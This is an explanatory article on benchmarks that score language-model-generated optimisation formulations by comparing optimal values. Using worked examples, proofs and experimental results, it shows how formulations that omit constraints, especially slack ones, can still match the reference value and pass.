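# Why matching the optimal value can miss omitted constraints in optimisation-formulation benchmarks

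## How benchmarks score a generated optimisation formulation

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best decision that a set of rules allows, such as the cheapest delivery plan that still reaches every customer. Computers have long done the searching, but people still do most of the earlier work of turning a description in ordinary words into equations that the software can read. This work takes training. In *OptiMUS*, AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell (2024) cite a survey in which 81% of the users of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, held advanced degrees.

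Large language models can now write these equations. Researchers measure how well they do it with benchmarks, which are collections of written problems with known answers. Most evaluators solve the equations that the model wrote and check only whether the best value the decision can reach matches the recorded one. If it does, the answer counts as correct. But equations with a requirement missing can also produce the right value.

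### A small problem, written out

*OptiBench Meets ReSocratic* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one example problem about extracting metal from ore by two processes. Each run of process J yields 5 units of metal, uses 8 units of water and produces 3 units of pollution. Each run of process P yields 9 units of metal, uses 6 units of water and produces 5 units of pollution. There are 1,500 units of water available, and pollution may not exceed 1,350 units. The task is to find how many runs of each process yield the most metal.

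The variables are the quantities to choose, here the number of runs j and p. The objective is the quantity to maximise (or, in other problems, minimise), here 5j + 9p. The constraints are the rules any plan must obey, here 8j + 6p ≤ 1,500 for the water and 3j + 5p ≤ 1,350 for the pollution. The runs must also be whole numbers no smaller than zero, although the text doesn't state this. The feasible set is all pairs of j and p that satisfy every constraint.

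Process P produces 1.5 units of metal for each unit of water and process J only 0.625, so the best plan in that set uses all the water for P. That allows 250 runs, which produce 2,250 units of metal and 1,250 units of pollution. The plan (j = 0, p = 250) is the optimal solution, and 2,250 is the optimal value.

For bigger problems people use a solver, a program such as Gurobi that takes the objective and constraints and returns an optimal solution with its value. It may instead report that the problem is infeasible (no plan satisfies all the constraints) or unbounded (the objective can improve without limit). AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues point out that an unbounded result may come from accidentally leaving out a constraint.

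A problem is a linear program when its objective and constraints only add up multiples of the variables and the variables may take fractional values. If some variables must be whole numbers, it is a mixed-integer linear program. Requiring whole numbers can change the answer. With 1,503 units of water, the linear program's solution would be 250.5 runs of process P, producing 2,254.5 units of metal, while the solution to the whole-number version would stay at 250 runs and 2,250 units.

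The mine may have a different amount of water next month, but the same reasoning will apply, so it helps to write the problem once with letters in place of the data: maximise a₁j + a₂p subject to w₁j + w₂p ≤ W and q₁j + q₂p ≤ Q, where j and p are non-negative whole numbers. This is a formulation. Filling in the data (5, 9, 1,500 and the rest) gives an instance, which is what a solver can solve. A firm that plans every month will have many instances to solve, so it needs the formulation to be right, but a benchmark usually tests the formulation on only one instance.

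### From the text to the score

The evaluator gives the language model the problem text, sometimes with a description of a data file, and the model writes a formulation that a solver can use. For MAMO, the benchmark introduced in *LLMs for Mathematical Modeling* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a plain-text file in a standard notation for linear programs. OptiMUS, a system of cooperating language-model agents, writes Python code that calls the solver Gurobi. The evaluator then runs the file or code and compares the resulting optimal value with the one stored in the benchmark. Code that crashes counts as a failure. The reported accuracy is the share of problems for which the values match.

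Many papers call optimal-value matching "execution accuracy", which *EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) defines as equality of the two formulations' optimal values.

Exact equality would be too strict for computer arithmetic, so evaluators allow a tolerance. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, use a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so in the metal problem any value within 0.225 of 2,250 would pass. If the benchmark's label is "No Best Solution", they require the candidate to be infeasible or unbounded. Huang and colleagues use the same relative tolerance but also accept an absolute difference of at most 0.01, or less if the stored answer has more than two decimal places. The absolute tolerance matters when the stored answer is close to zero, because a tiny rounding error is then large in relative terms. Li, Huang and colleagues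 (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, use a much stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and also require the solver to report that it found an optimum.

Comparing optimal values catches errors that a solver's status report cannot. The status "optimal" means that the solver found the best solution to the formulation it was given, but that formulation may be wrong. Li and colleagues ran 6,171 programs from 11 language models, and 4,602 of them ended with the status "optimal", but 338 of these had the wrong value. Missing constraints are often the cause of failures. When AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues sorted the failures of OptiMUS on one set of easy problems, missing or wrong constraints accounted for 36%.

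In the metal problem, the evaluator would reject a candidate that omits the water limit, because it would use the whole pollution allowance on 270 runs of process P and return 2,430, but a candidate that omits the pollution limit would return 2,250 and pass.

### From comparing equations to comparing values

NL4Opt, the first benchmark in this field, began as a competition. Its organisers compared the objective and constraints the system had written with a reference formulation, meaning the one that the benchmark's creators take to be correct. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces the change to *Chain-of-Experts* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which put the generated formulation through a solver and compared the final objective value instead. The idea came from mathematical word problems, where a grader looks only at the final answer.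 The language model produces that answer itself in a word problem, but in optimisation it writes the formulation and the solver computes the value.

Other benchmark developers quickly adopted execution accuracy. Zhai and colleagues name NLP4LP (the dataset released with OptiMUS), MAMO and IndustryOR as benchmarks that rely on it. By July 2026, Li and Hai, who also list OptMATH, wrote that the field measures its progress "almost exclusively" by execution accuracy. EfficientOpt, which Li and colleagues built in 2026 from MAMO and OptMATH problems, uses it to check correctness before comparing speed. Developers have also begun to use it to train language models.

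The benchmarks differ in where they keep the data and in what they compare.

| Benchmark | Test problems | Where the numbers are | What evaluators compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | In the text | Written declarations at first, the optimal value in later work |
| IndustryOR | 100 | In the text | Optimal value |
| MAMO, optimisation part | 863 | In the text | Optimal value |
| OptiBench | 605 | In the text | Optimal value and all variables |
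| ComplexOR | 37 | Separate from the text | Optimal value |
| NLP4LP | 269 (67 at first release) | Separate, with one sample data file | Optimal value |
| EfficientOpt | 561 | Separate, with one fixed instance | Optimal value |

When a problem's numbers are written into its description, the problem has only one instance. Keeping the data separate would let an evaluator run the same code on other numbers. NLP4LP and EfficientOpt separate the data but don't supply other numbers. Each NLP4LP problem consists of a description, one sample data file and one optimal value, and EfficientOpt runs every program on one fixed set of data. Each candidate formulation is therefore tested only once, on data that was not chosen to expose mistakes.

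OptiBench, by Yang and colleagues, has a stricter test than the other benchmarks. It stores the value of every variable along with the objective, and a problem counts as solved only if all of them match. (A different benchmark, also called OptiBench, has 816 problems with separate data and compares the structure of the two formulations instead.) The extra check catches candidates that reach the right total with the wrong plan. It would not catch the missing pollution limit, because that candidate also returns the right plan of no runs of J and 250 of P.

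Comparing plans can also go wrong when several plans tie for the best. Suppose process J yielded 12 units of metal per run instead of 5. Then 3 runs of J and 246 of P would yield 2,250 units, the same as 250 runs of P alone. A solver could return either plan, and an evaluator who had stored only one would reject a correct formulation if the solver returned the other.

### Why evaluators chose it

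The main advantage of comparing optimal values is that nobody has to match the candidate's variables to the reference's. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that accelerates steadily from rest. One person may describe it by its position and another by its velocity. The equations differ, but both give the same distance after five seconds, so comparing answers treats the two descriptions alike.

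Correct formulations can differ far more than that. In one EfficientOpt task, a company must assign departments to cities while taking account of the communication costs between them. GPT-5.5 used 5,472 yes-or-no variables, many of them for pairs of departments. The experts' reference formulation used 288 and handled the pairs with continuous variables. The optimal values agree. In another task, where several production blocks share a pool of labour, GPT-5.5 wrote one variable for the intensity of each way of running each block, while the experts wrote the dual, a second linear program whose variables are prices and whose optimal value provably equals that of the first. There is no sensible way to line up quantities with prices one by one, and optimal-value matching has no need to. (A user who wants to know how much to produce would still have to recover the plan from the dual, and Li and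 colleagues say explicitly that the optimal value alone is insufficient when a task requires the decisions themselves.)

The method also needs only one solver run per candidate and no expert. Li and Hai report solving times on the order of milliseconds for the small word problems that dominate these benchmarks. Larger problems take longer. On EfficientOpt, the median time for correct programs was between 23 and 36 seconds, depending on the language model. That is still far less time than an expert would need to read and compare two formulations.

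Huang and colleagues also defend the method on principle. They argue that the purpose of writing down a decision problem is to get an accurate answer, and that a well-constructed formulation will lead to one. This seems right, but an evaluator has to infer in the other direction, from the answer to the formulation. That inference requires faulty formulations always to produce wrong answers, and Huang and colleagues claim only that they "typically" do. The survey by Xiao and colleagues lists as the method's notable limitation that a correct objective value does not guarantee a correct formulation.

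### Correct formulations that fail

This kind of scoring can produce false acceptances, where a wrong candidate (such as the one without the pollution limit) scores as correct, and false rejections, where a correct candidate scores as wrong. Two sources of false rejections are well documented.

The simpler case is a change of units. If the stored optimal value is 2,250 dollars and the candidate formulation uses cents, it returns 225,000 and the comparison fails. Zhai and colleagues identify this sensitivity to rescaling as the clear limitation of execution accuracy. Li and Hai prove that multiplying the whole objective by a positive number leaves the optimal plans unchanged, so the decision is still correct. An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by stating the unit in the problem text.

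Incorrect reference answers are harder to deal with. For their survey, Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors in the benchmarks, with at least three checking each problem. They found faults in at least 54% of the problems in IndustryOR and at least 26.4% of those in NL4Opt. The easier part of MAMO had the lowest rate, at least 8.13%, while its harder part, OptiBench, NLP4LP and ComplexOR were all between 16% and 25%. These figures also count texts with logical errors and problems whose parameters make them unsolvable, so they are not rates of false rejection.

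Li and Hai made a narrower check on NL4Opt, which has two official records of each answer, an annotated formulation and a published optimal value. They could pair the two records for 207 test problems. They solved each annotated formulation twice, once allowing fractions and once with whole numbers only, and in 18 cases (about 9%) neither result agreed with the published value. The mismatch alone does not show which record is wrong, but a candidate that agrees with the annotation will fail on all 18 when scored against the published value.

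Such errors can enter when a benchmark is built. The answers in NLP4LP come from textbook solution manuals or from solving the problem by hand. For the synthetic part of MAMO, Huang and colleagues started from equations with random numbers, computed the answer, and had GPT-4 write a story to fit them. The stored value is right for the original equations, but the story may describe a slightly different problem. Their reviewers corrected 40 of the 211 harder problems before release, and the survey still found faults in at least 23.7% of that set.

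A wrong stored value can also produce false acceptances. If the person who computed it left out a constraint that changes the optimal value, candidates that omit the same constraint will match the stored value, and correct ones will fail.

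## When a missing constraint leaves the optimal value unchanged

In the metal problem, the candidate without a pollution limit passed because its best plan, 250 runs of process P, stayed within the limit anyway. Whenever a formulation's only error is a missing constraint and optimal-value matching doesn't catch it, the formulation likewise has at least one best plan that satisfies the constraint.

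### The exact condition

Leaving a constraint out of a maximisation problem keeps every feasible plan and may add others, so the optimal value either stays the same or rises. (In a minimisation problem, it stays the same or falls.) If a candidate's value is worse than the reference value, a missing constraint can't be the reason, so either the candidate contains some other mistake or the reference is wrong.

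Removing a constraint leaves the optimal value unchanged exactly when some optimal solution of the reduced problem, the one without the constraint, satisfies the missing constraint. Such a solution is feasible for the full problem, so the full problem reaches the reduced problem's optimal value. It cannot do better, because every solution feasible for the full problem is also feasible for the reduced one. Conversely, if the two optimal values are equal, any optimal solution of the full problem is also optimal for the reduced problem, and it satisfies the missing constraint. The converse assumes that the full problem has an optimal solution, which is true of every linear program with a finite optimal value.

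The same argument applies to constraints of any form, to several missing constraints at once, and to the requirement that a variable be a whole number. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists that requirement, along with non-binding constraints, among the things a candidate can drop and still match the reference value. In the metal problem, dropping the whole-number requirement changes the optimal value with 1,503 units of water but not with 1,500.

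### A workshop with a sales limit

*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026), which presents a method for proving that two formulations are equivalent, gives a small example of an omission that optimal-value matching misses. A workshop makes x desks, which earn $50 each, and y bookshelves, which earn $30 each. Each desk or bookshelf takes one hour of machine time, and the workshop has 100 hours. It can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The correct instance maximises 50x + 30y subject to x + y ≤ 100, y ≤ 70 and x, y ≥ 0. The candidate leaves out y ≤ 70.

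Both versions have the same optimal solution (100 desks and no bookshelves) and the same optimal value ($5,000), so an evaluator who compares either the solutions or the values will accept the candidate.

Now suppose the profit on a bookshelf rises to $60. The workshop should make the 70 bookshelves it can sell and use the remaining 30 hours for desks, which earns 4,200 + 1,500 = $5,700. Without the sales limit, the solver returns a plan of 100 bookshelves and a profit of $6,000. Only 70 of them sell, so the workshop earns $4,200, which is $1,500 less than the correct plan would have earned, before counting the cost of materials for the 30 unsold bookshelves.

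At the original profits, changing the limit on bookshelves never reveals the omission. Whatever the limit is, 50x + 30y is at most 50(x + y), which is at most 5,000. The plan of 100 desks reaches 5,000 and satisfies every limit because it contains no bookshelves. The correct and faulty formulations therefore have the same optimal value whether the workshop can sell 70 bookshelves, 10 or none.

In the metal problem, the best plan produces 1,250 units of pollution, so cutting the pollution limit from 1,350 to 1,000 would expose the omission. The correct value would fall to 1,800, but the candidate would still return 2,250. The two problems differ because the metal plan uses most of its pollution allowance, while the workshop's plan uses none of its bookshelf allowance.

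Without the sales limit, the solver gives all the machine hours to whichever product earns more profit per hour. If that is the desk, the plan contains no bookshelves, so it satisfies any limit on their sales and the omission leaves the optimal value unchanged. If it is the bookshelf, the omission changes the value only when there is enough machine time to make more bookshelves than the workshop can sell. The table lists several changes to the data, each made separately to the original instance.

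| Data | Correct plan and value | Plan and value without the limit | What that plan earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 desks, $5,000 | 100 desks, $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Sales limit of 0 | 100 desks, $5,000 | 100 desks, $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Bookshelf profit of $60 | 30 desks and 70 bookshelves, $5,700 | 100 bookshelves, $6,000 | $4,200 |
| Bookshelf profit of $60, only 60 machine hours | 60 bookshelves, $3,600 | 60 bookshelves, $3,600 | $3,600 |
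| Half an hour per bookshelf | 65 desks and 70 bookshelves, $5,350 | 200 bookshelves, $6,000 | $2,100 |

If both products earn $50, every plan that uses all 100 hours is worth $5,000, so the optimal value is the same with or without the sales limit. The condition requires only that some optimal solution of the reduced problem obey the limit, and some do. But the solver may return one that doesn't, such as 100 bookshelves, in which case the workshop sells only 70 of them and earns $3,500. The candidate then matches the reference value even though its plan exceeds the sales limit on the instance used to score it.

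The tolerance in the comparison makes this slightly worse. At a bookshelf profit of $50.01, the tie disappears, and without the limit the only optimal plan is 100 bookshelves, with a calculated profit of $5,001. The correct value is $5,000.70. The 30-cent difference is within the relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ that Li and Hai use, although the plan would earn about 30% less than the correct one.

A second mistake can also hide an omission that would otherwise change the optimal value. If the true bookshelf profit is $60, a candidate that omits the sales limit and also mistakenly uses a profit of $57 will give a solution of 100 bookshelves and a value of $5,700, which is the correct value.

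### Why slack constraints are invisible in a linear program

The sales limit is slack at the original optimum because the workshop could sell 70 bookshelves but makes none. In a linear program, this guarantees that omitting the limit does not change the optimal value.

Suppose s is an optimal plan of the full problem, and a constraint g ≤ b is slack there, so that g(s) < b, where g is a linear function of the variables. Suppose also that removing this constraint allows a better plan, r. Then r must break the constraint, so g(r) > b, because otherwise r would be feasible in the full problem and s would not be optimal.

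A mixture of the two plans has the form (1 − t)s + tr, with t between 0 and 1. Every other constraint is linear and holds for both s and r, so it holds for every mixture. As t grows from 0 to 1, g rises linearly from g(s), which is below b, to g(r), which is above it. It equals b when t = (b − g(s)) / (g(r) − g(s)), which is greater than zero. That mixture satisfies every constraint, including the missing one. Its objective value is strictly between that of s and the higher value of r, so it is better than s. But s was optimal, so no such r can exist.

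In the workshop example, when the profit on a bookshelf is $60, making 100 desks earns $5,000 and leaves the sales limit slack, while making 100 bookshelves earns $6,000 but violates the limit. Going 70% of the way from the first plan to the second gives 30 desks and 70 bookshelves, which is allowed and earns $5,700, so making 100 desks can't be optimal.

*Distributed Random Convex Programming via Constraints Consensus* (2012) gives essentially this proof for the wider class of convex problems, in which every mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed. The proof also works for several slack constraints at once, since one can stop at the first one the mixture reaches. A candidate could therefore omit every constraint that is slack at the reference solution and still return the right value. For the workshop, that would leave only the machine-hours constraint and the rule that the number of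 bookshelves can't be negative.

Comparing optimal values can also detect only a limited number of the possible single omissions. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), citing a theorem of Calafiore and Campi, states that in a convex problem with n variables, at most n of the constraints change the solution when removed one at a time. If removing a constraint changes the optimal value, it also changes the solution, so the same bound applies to values. In a linear program with 10 variables and 40 constraints (including those that keep variables from going negative), at least 30 of the constraints could each be omitted on its own without changing the value. The workshop has two variables and four constraints, and the two that could each be omitted are the sales limit and the rule that the number of desks can't be negative.

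People who write formulations by hand tend to include many such constraints. In *Techniques for Removing Nonbinding Constraints and Extraneous Variables from Linear Programming Problems*, Thompson, Tonge and Zionts (1966) observed that analysts include constraints that turn out not to bind because they fear leaving out a necessary one. They were concerned about the extra computing time, but the same habit means that a careful reference formulation may contain many constraints that one instance cannot test.

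### Shadow prices

A constraint's shadow price is how much the optimal value would improve if the constraint's limit were one unit looser. At the original profits, the shadow price of the sales limit is zero because the workshop makes no bookshelves. At a bookshelf profit of $60, it is $10 because each extra bookshelf replaces a desk, which earns $10 less. The shadow price stays at $10 until the hours run out at 100 bookshelves, so removing the limit of 70 adds 30 × $10 = $300, raising the optimal value from $5,700 to $6,000.

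Solvers find these prices from the dual. Leaving a constraint out of the original problem is equivalent to fixing its price at zero in the dual. If some optimal set of prices already gives the constraint a price of zero, leaving it out does not change the optimal value. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) proves the converse for convex problems, that if removing a constraint leaves the optimal value unchanged, some optimal set of prices gives it a price of zero. A solver reports only one optimal set, so it may report a nonzero price for a constraint even when another optimal set gives that constraint a price of zero.

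### Where the word "non-binding" misleads

Omitting a slack constraint can change the optimal value, and omitting a binding one can leave it unchanged.

The first half fails when variables must be whole numbers. Suppose x can be 0, 1 or 2, and the task is to maximise x subject to x ≤ 1.5. The optimal value is 1, which leaves the constraint slack by 0.5, but removing the constraint raises the optimal value to 2. The proof by mixtures fails because x cannot take values between 1 and 2. The same happens in the metal problem with 1,503 units of water. The best whole-number plan is 250 runs, which leaves 3 units of water unused, but without the water limit it is 270 runs. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) notes the same failure for non-convex problems in general. Optimal-value matching can therefore catch some omissions of slack constraints in whole-number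 problems that it would miss in a linear program.

The second half fails when another constraint keeps the same plan optimal. Suppose the workshop also has 200 planks of wood, and a desk takes 2 planks and a bookshelf 3. At the original profits the best plan is still 100 desks, which uses all the hours and all the planks, so both constraints bind. If either limit is removed, the other still keeps the best plan at 100 desks. A candidate can therefore omit either one and return $5,000, but if it omits both, the problem is unbounded. The shadow prices are also ambiguous, because the solver may return $50 per hour and $0 per plank, or $0 per hour and $25 per plank.

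Telgen (1978), in *Redundant and Non-Binding Constraints in Linear Programming Problems*, found earlier definitions unsatisfactory because they counted a constraint as binding whenever it held with equality at an optimum, even if removing it changed nothing. He defines a constraint as non-binding if removing it leaves the set of optimal solutions the same. He considers constraints one at a time, because several may be removable individually but not together. His definition is stricter than optimal-value matching. In the workshop with equal profits, removing the sales limit adds optimal solutions, so Telgen would not call the limit non-binding, even though the optimal value doesn't change.

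### What can happen on new data

The most obvious danger is a plan that nobody can carry out. If the mine has 1,800 units of water next month, solving the candidate without a pollution limit gives 300 runs of process P and 2,700 units of metal. Those runs produce 1,500 units of pollution, 150 over the limit. The correct plan is 270 runs and 2,430 units of metal. The omission doesn't affect the optimal value until the water supply exceeds 1,620 units, so a firm could use the formulation for months before it produced an infeasible plan.

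A missing limit can also make the plan switch entirely from one product to another after a small change in profit. When the profit per bookshelf rises from $49 to $51, the correct plan changes from 100 desks to 30 desks and 70 bookshelves, while the faulty formulation's plan changes from all desks to all bookshelves. At $51, the faulty formulation's optimal value is $5,100, less than 1% above the correct $5,070, but its plan would earn only $3,570.

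Sometimes the solver returns no plan, a failure that is at least easy to notice. Suppose the workshop starts buying its bookshelves ready-made, so that they take no machine time. The correct plan is 100 desks and 70 bookshelves, worth $7,100. Without the sales limit, the problem is unbounded because the solver can add bookshelves forever.

A missing constraint is harder to spot when it would have made the problem infeasible. Suppose the formulation also has a minimum number of bookshelves, which was zero in the original data, and a new contract raises it to 80. The workshop can't sell that many, so the correct formulation is infeasible, and the solver reports this. The candidate omits the sales limit, so it returns an ordinary-looking answer of 20 desks and 80 bookshelves for $3,400.

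### Omissions that do no harm

Some missing constraints never matter, because the remaining ones already enforce them. *On Trivial and Binding Constraints in Programming Problems* calls a constraint trivial if deleting it does not enlarge the feasible set. Telgen calls such a constraint redundant and stresses that redundancy doesn't depend on the objective. For example, if a text mentions that the workshop can't make more desks than it has machine hours, a candidate formulation can omit this constraint because it follows from x + y ≤ H and y ≥ 0 for any number of machine hours H.

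One can test whether a constraint in a linear program is redundant by removing it and maximising its left-hand side subject to the other constraints. If the maximum is within the constraint's limit, the constraint is redundant. For the sales limit, maximising y subject to x + y ≤ 100 gives 100, which is more than 70, so the limit is not redundant, even though removing it leaves the original problem's optimal value unchanged.

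But this test covers only one instance. With 60 machine hours, the largest possible y is 60, so the sales limit is redundant on that instance, and changing the profits could not reveal that it is missing. With a second machine, the limit is no longer redundant. An omission is certain to be harmless only if the other constraints imply the missing one for all admissible data, meaning all the numbers the formulation might reasonably receive. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines equivalence over the whole range of data. For every choice of data, an optimal solution of one formulation must translate into an optimal solution of the other, and if one is infeasible or unbounded, the other must also be infeasible or unbounded.

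Deciding which data are admissible can take judgement. In another example from Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, a company buys at least 100 units of material from two suppliers. One charges $4 a unit and can supply 60, and the other charges $6 and can supply 70, so the cheapest purchase costs $480. Suppose the text had asked for exactly 100 units and a candidate wrote "at least 100", omitting the upper limit. The remaining constraints do not imply that limit, since they allow the company to buy up to 130 units. But as long as both prices are positive, buying more than 100 units only adds to the cost, so no optimal plan exceeds 100. The omission could matter only if a price fell to zero or below, and whether to count that as a real possibility depends on what the company is buying.

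## How often wrong formulations pass

Whether omitting a constraint changes the optimal value depends on the constraint and the data, so finding out how often omissions go unnoticed requires experiments. These can measure both the share of wrong formulations that pass, which is how often the check misses an error, and the share of passing formulations that are wrong, which shows how far to trust a benchmark score. The second rate also depends on how often the language model makes mistakes.

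Suppose 40% of omissions leave the optimal value unchanged. A language model that writes 80 correct formulations and 20 with a missing constraint will score 88%, because 8 of the faulty ones pass. About 9% of its accepted formulations will be wrong. A weaker model that writes 50 correct formulations and 50 with a missing constraint will score 70%, and about 29% of its accepted formulations will be wrong. Checking only the optimal value therefore adds 8 points to the stronger model's score and 20 points to the weaker one's.

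### Deliberate errors

The most direct way to measure the share of wrong formulations that pass is to add errors to correct ones. Li and Hai did this with 326 annotated formulations from NL4OPT, making up to three mutants (copies with one error each) per formulation for each kind of error. They then compared each mutant's optimal value on the original data with the correct value.

Of the 5,545 mutants with one of eight kinds of error, 1,321 (23.8%) still had the correct optimal value, so optimal-value matching would accept them even if every reference value in the benchmark were right. The table gives the rate for each kind of error, with an example from the metal problem, where the correct value is 2,250.

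| Error | Example in the metal problem | Value of the example | Mutants | Share with the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint left out | No pollution limit | 2,250 | 846 | 42% |
| Coefficient replaced by a constant | Process P always produces 4 units of pollution | 2,250 | 755 | 36% |
| Limit replaced by a constant | The pollution limit is always 2,000 | 2,250 | 709 | 34% |
| Two coefficients swapped in one constraint | J produces 5 units of pollution and P produces 3 | 2,250 | 720 | 33% |
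| Term missing from the objective | Metal from process J doesn't count | 2,250 | 647 | 15% |
| Two limits swapped | 1,350 units of water, 1,500 of pollution | 2,025 | 693 | 12% |
| Inequality reversed | Pollution must be at least 1,350 | None (infeasible) | 849 | 5% |
| Wrong direction of optimisation | Produce as little metal as possible | 0 | 326 | 1% |

Omissions pass most often because, as proved earlier, leaving out a slack constraint in a linear program never changes the optimal value. Any other mistake in a slack constraint changes the value only if the altered constraint rules out the best plan. A candidate with a pollution limit of 2,000 still allows 250 runs of process P and returns 2,250, but one with a limit of 1,000 returns 1,800. Reversing the inequality always rules out the best plan, because a plan that leaves a constraint slack violates the reversed version.

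The proof requires variables that can take fractional values, and the NL4OPT annotations seem to meet this condition. Li and Hai also asked language models to judge some of the original formulations. Most of the errors the models wrongly reported were missing whole-number requirements, which the annotations do not impose.

Mistakes in the objective are easier to detect because they change the value of every plan that uses the affected product. Dropping the metal from process J goes unnoticed only because the best plan has no runs of J, whereas dropping it from process P would cut the optimal value to 935.

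In two of the classes, a constant replaces a number that should come from the data. If the constant equals the original number, the mutant gives the right answer on the original instance and fails only on other data. Only about a third of these mutants kept the correct optimal value, so most of the constants must have differed from the original numbers. A language model that hard-codes every number correctly would pass every time, so the rates in the table understate how easily this error passes a test on one instance.

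The comparison that accepts 42% of omissions would reject nearly all harmless changes of scale. Li and Hai also made 326 mutants by doubling the whole objective, and about 95% of them had a different optimal value. (The others must have had an optimal value of zero.)

Some of the mutants in the 42% may have been correct, because the missing constraint followed from the others for any data. The share may also differ for other kinds of problems. A linear program with n variables has at most n constraints that change the optimal value when removed individually, so comparing optimal values should miss a larger share of omissions when constraints far outnumber variables.

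Some omissions are much easier to catch. Li and Hai describe a bakery chain that must choose which of three depots to operate, and a depot can ship only if the chain pays to operate it. Deleting this rule for the Brook depot lowers the optimal cost from $2,760 to $2,150, because the solution can then include shipments from Brook without its $610 operating cost. Omitting a rule will usually change the optimal value if the rule prevents solutions from using something without counting its cost. The benchmarks Li and Hai used contain no problems of this kind.

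### Errors that language models make

The pooled figure of 23.8% depends on how many mutants of each kind Li and Hai made. A language model that mostly leaves out constraints would have a higher rate, and one that mostly reverses inequalities would have a lower one. Real candidates can also contain several mistakes, which probably makes a wrong optimal value more likely. To find out how many accepted formulations are wrong, someone has to read passing formulations written by a language model.

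Li and Hai did this for part of their data. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, write eight candidate formulations for each of 239 NL4OPT problems, and 562 of the 1,912 candidates returned the right optimal value. They then tested these 562 by changing numbers in the problem and checking whether the optimal value responded as the text implies. Of these, 155 failed at least one test. A language model first judged all 155 against the problem text. People then checked every case the model labelled a genuine violation or uncertain, and a random sample of the rest.

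Five of the 155 (3.2%) did use a number in the wrong role. Some turned an upper limit into a lower limit, which can pass when other parts of the problem push the plan to that limit. Suppose a firm has to deliver 60 boxes at the lowest cost in a van that holds at most 60. A candidate that requires the van to carry at least 60 boxes will return the same plan and the same cost as the correct formulation. If the firm later had to deliver 80 boxes, the correct formulation would be infeasible, but the candidate would return a plan with all 80 in the van.

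Another 31 (20.0%) were unfaithful to the text in other ways. They contained constraints that the language model had invented, that pointed the wrong way or that were vacuous (excluded nothing). A vacuous constraint can amount to an omission, since the requirement appears in the formulation but has no effect. The remaining 119 candidates were faithful to the text but had failed the tests because a language model had mislabelled numbers in the problem, for example by treating the amount of material used per item as a limit.

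At least 36 of the 562 accepted candidates (6.4%) were wrong. Rejecting them would lower the share of candidates accepted from 29.4% to 27.5%. The true number of wrong candidates could be higher, because nobody examined the 407 that passed all the tests. In the form that Li and Hai used here, the tests caught none of the 846 omission mutants, because the expected results came partly from the candidate itself and a missing constraint leaves nothing to test. The adjudication could therefore have missed most omitted constraints, which are the errors that pass most often. The lower bound also depends partly on a language model's judgement, since people checked only a sample of the cases that the model classified with high confidence as not being role violations.

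These figures also come from one weak generator. When Li and Hai took a single answer per problem, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right value on 35.1% of the NL4OPT problems, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-V4-flash. A stricter version of the tests, designed to ignore mislabelled numbers, still flagged 13 of the 562 accepted Qwen candidates. It flagged only one DeepSeek candidate for NL4OPT, even though nearly all of them had the right value. This suggests the stronger language model makes fewer such mistakes, but the lenient version can't detect omissions either.

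Experts have checked a smaller set of outputs more thoroughly. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies robust optimisation, which looks for a plan that stays feasible for every value the uncertain numbers can take within a given range. The language model rewrites such a problem, given in mathematical notation, as an ordinary formulation called the robust counterpart. Evaluators then solve the counterpart and compare optimal values.

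The metal problem shows how a wrong counterpart can pass. Suppose each run of process P produces between 4.8 and 5.2 units of pollution. A robust plan must stay within the limit of 1,350 units even at 5.2 units per run. The plan of 250 runs meets this requirement because it produces at most 1,300 units. A counterpart that ignored the uncertainty would still return the correct value of 2,250.

Three experts in operations research audited 128 counterparts, two for each of 64 problems, and judged the mathematics before looking at the code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one counterpart for each problem without help and the other with AutoREM, which gives the language model notes drawn from its earlier mistakes.

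Without the notes, 58 of the 64 counterparts returned the reference value, and 3 of those 58 were wrong (about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 14%). The experts found 8 wrong counterparts in this set, so optimal-value matching caught 5 and missed 3. With the notes, 62 counterparts returned the reference value and all were correct. The only wrong counterpart in that set failed the comparison. Across both sets, 3 of 9 wrong counterparts passed, which is in the same range as the rates for mutants, but nine cases are too few to establish a rate. The audit describes the three mistakes only as structural, so they may not have been omissions.

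Optimal-value matching made the two methods look closer than they were. The experts judged the language model right on 87.5% of the problems without the notes and 98.4% with them, a gap of 10.9 points. Matching gave 90.6% and 96.9%, a gap of 6.3 points. It raised the score without the notes because some wrong counterparts passed. It lowered the score with the notes by 1.5 points because a second language model, which turns counterparts into code, introduced an error into a correct one. In another case, the second model's change to a correct counterpart wasn't binding, so the faulty code still returned the right value.

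### Formulations that run but are wrong

Some published figures on wrong formulations are much larger, but they don't measure how often optimal-value matching accepts a wrong formulation. Li and Hai cite a gap of up to 90 percentage points between the share of formulations for which a solver finds a feasible plan and the share that are correct. The figure comes from Lian and colleagues' work on ReLoop, a system that tests formulations by making extreme changes to their data. Many of the formulations in that gap return the wrong optimal value, so optimal-value matching would reject them.

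In *ModelEquivBench*, Zhu and Xu (2026) gave 173 problems, each in two wordings, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5, and obtained 686 candidates that ran and produced a readable formulation. They then looked for exact proofs that each candidate agreed with the reference formulation, or differed from it, in several separate respects. They proved at least one difference for 109 candidates (16%), all of which would have passed if the only test was whether the code ran. For 95 of these, they proved that the optimal value was different, so comparing optimal values would have caught them.

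### A study with no false acceptances

Zhu and Xu also ran a value-matching program on the 686 candidates. It accepted 331, and they report no false acceptances for any of the three language models. These models are much stronger than Qwen2.5-7B, so the result could mean that false acceptance has become rare.

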